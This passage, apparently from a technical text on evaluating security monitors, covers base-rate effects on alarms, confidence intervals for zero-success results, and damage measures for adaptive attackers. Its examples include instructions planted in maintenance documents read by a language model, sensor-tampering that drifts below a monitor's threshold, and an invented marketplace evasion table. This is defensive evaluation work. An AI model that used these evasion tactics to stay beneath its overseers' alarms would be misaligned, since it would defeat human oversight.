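Many experiments use equal numbers of attacks and benign inputs. In such an experiment (p = 50%), 98.9% of alarms from the monitor that detects 90% of attacks would be correct, compared with 0.89% on the marketplace. For half of the marketplace alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009% while the monitor still detected 90% of attacks.

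### Small counts

A result of zero is weaker evidence than it looks when the sample is small. Suppose evaluators make 40 attempts against a monitor and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁴⁰. The usual exact 95% interval runs up to the value of p at which that chance is only 2.5%:

(1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.025, so p ≈ 8.8%

An attack that works one time in 12 could therefore easily have produced no successes. (The audit example earlier used a one-sided limit, which puts the whole 5% on one side. It would give 7.2% here.)

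False-positive rates have the same problem. NeuroTrace's two false positives in 200 benign images would give an interval from about 0.1% to 3.6% if the threshold had been fixed beforehand. On a million benign uploads, that is between about 1,200 and 36,000 false alarms.

A confidence interval covers only chance variation among attempts of the same kind. Running a badly designed attack 4,000 times would give a very low upper limit on the evasion rate but would not show how often a better attack would succeed. The attempts must also be independent, which is doubtful if most are variations on a few templates.

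An evaluation can report zero successful attacks because of how it defines success. In the engine monitor built by Arunkumar and colleagues, a language model reads maintenance documents and decides what to do with each engine. An attacker can plant false instructions in those documents. The researchers added a second check that rejects any decision about urgency that differs from what a fixed rule derives from the sensor readings. None of 300 planted instructions succeeded, which would ordinarily put an upper limit of 1.2% on the success rate. But the researchers define success as a decision that differs from the rule, so the check stops every such attack by design. They acknowledge this and treat the zero as a test of whether the software works as intended. Instructions that altered other details, such as part numbers, succeeded 16% of the time.

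### Damage while undetected

An attacker who knows a monitor's threshold may always be able to stay below it. The detection rate against him is then zero, however good or bad the monitor is. A more informative measure is the greatest harm he can do without setting off an alarm:

damage = max H(a), over actions a with g(a) ≤ φ

H is the harm from an action, in whatever unit matters to the operator. For the data thief described earlier, it was megabytes.

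The engine study measures harm by wrong maintenance decisions. A neural network predicts from recent sensor data how many cycles an engine has left. An attacker who can slightly alter the readings tries to make a healthy engine look close to failure, so that the operator will order needless maintenance. Arunkumar and colleagues call this a false alarm, but it is the harm the attacker wants, and the monitor raises no alert.

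The evaluation compared two monitors. One accepts any prediction whose margin of error fits within a fixed range, with some tolerance. The other, called the physics clock, compares each prediction with the engine's recent history. Remaining life should never rise and should fall by no more than one cycle per cycle of use, so a sudden drop is suspicious. The covert attacker knows the monitor's rules and keeps every prediction within the limits it accepts. The table gives the share of healthy windows, or stretches of sensor data, in which this attacker can cause needless maintenance.

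| Covert attacker | Fixed range | Physics clock |
|---|---|---|
| Alters one window | 0.529 | 0.046 |
| Alters every window and plans each step afresh | 1.000 | 0.638 |

Neither monitor caught the persistent attacker before he did harm on any of the 100 test engines. Their detection rates are therefore the same, but the clock reduced the damage by more than a third.

The clock does much worse against the persistent attacker because each prediction it accepts joins the history against which the next one is checked. The attacker lowers the prediction a little at a time, and the standard for a normal prediction falls with it. Arunkumar and colleagues calculate that this takes at least 3.4 windows, so four in practice, for an engine with the maximum predicted life. (The calculation assumes that the system orders maintenance once the lower end of the prediction's margin of error falls below 25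 cycles, but the rule printed in the paper uses the upper end.) When they updated the clock's reference only at inspections every 25 cycles, the figure fell from 0.638 to 0.480. With inspections every 50 cycles, it rose to 0.655 because the reference was too old to track the engine closely.

The 0.638 is an upper bound for this kind of attack because the researchers let the attacker choose any prediction that small changes to the readings could produce, without requiring him to find those changes in real time. It also covers only needless maintenance, which they price at $200, compared with $50,000 for a missed failure. A persistent attacker who tried to make failing engines look healthy succeeded in 0.221 of cases under both monitors, the same rate as with no monitor.

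Even a measure of the damage done while an attacker is undetected doesn't cover an attacker who wants to be detected. Every alarm from this monitor sends the decision to a human, and an attacker who altered the readings to cause alarms forced a human decision in 96.1% of cases. A detection rate would count these cases as successes for the monitor, even though the attacker got the result he wanted.

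### One monitor at every tier

Results at a single tier can favour the wrong monitor. Arunkumar and colleagues also tested a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a set of readings lies from the normal pattern. A fixed attack never caused needless maintenance under this detector, but did so in 0.6% of healthy windows under the clock. When the attacker knew the threshold and altered a single window, the rate was 50.4% under the Mahalanobis detector and 4.6% under the clock. The clock may not keep this advantage against the persistent attacker, whose success rate against it was 63.8%, but no test of the Mahalanobis detector against that attacker is available.

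The table below is an invented example of how the marketplace could report its monitor's results. The evaluators set the monitor's threshold before the attacks, and it flagged 100 of 10,000 benign uploads, a false-positive rate of 1% (95% interval 0.8% to 1.2%). All four attackers started from the same 1,000 rifle photos and could change each colour value by up to 8/255. The classifier labelled every original "prohibited", so every evasion resulted from the attacker's changes. The query attacker's counts cover only the final version of each photo.

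The full-knowledge attacker could also use the other attackers' methods, and he kept whichever version of each photo worked. His joint attack found 97% of the adversarial examples that the evaluators had planted to test it, but his 76% is still a lower limit. The alarms row assumes a million uploads with 100 attacks that fool the classifier, and the last row assumes that a listing that evades the monitor stays up for three days.

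| | Unaware | Limited-knowledge | Query | Full-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows about the monitor | Nothing | Design and training method | Only what the verdicts reveal | All parameters and the threshold |
| Access | Classifier's gradients | Classifier's gradients and a surrogate monitor | Up to 500 verdicts per photo | Gradients of both components |
| Search | Attack on the classifier alone | Joint optimisation on the surrogate | Guided by verdicts | Joint optimisation, plus the other attackers' methods |
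| Fooled the classifier | 900 of 1,000 | 850 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 950 of 1,000 |
| Flagged among those | 810 (90%) | 510 (60%) | 400 (67%) | 190 (20%) |
| Joint evasion rate (95% interval) | 9% (7–11%) | 34% (31–37%) | 20% (18–23%) | 76% (73–79%) |
| Joint evasion rate at 4/255 | 4% | 15% | 8% | 41% |
| True and false alarms per million uploads | 90 and 9,999 | 60 and 9,999 | 67 and 9,999 | 20 and 9,999 |
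| Total days on sale per 100 attempts | 27 | 102 | 60 | 228 |
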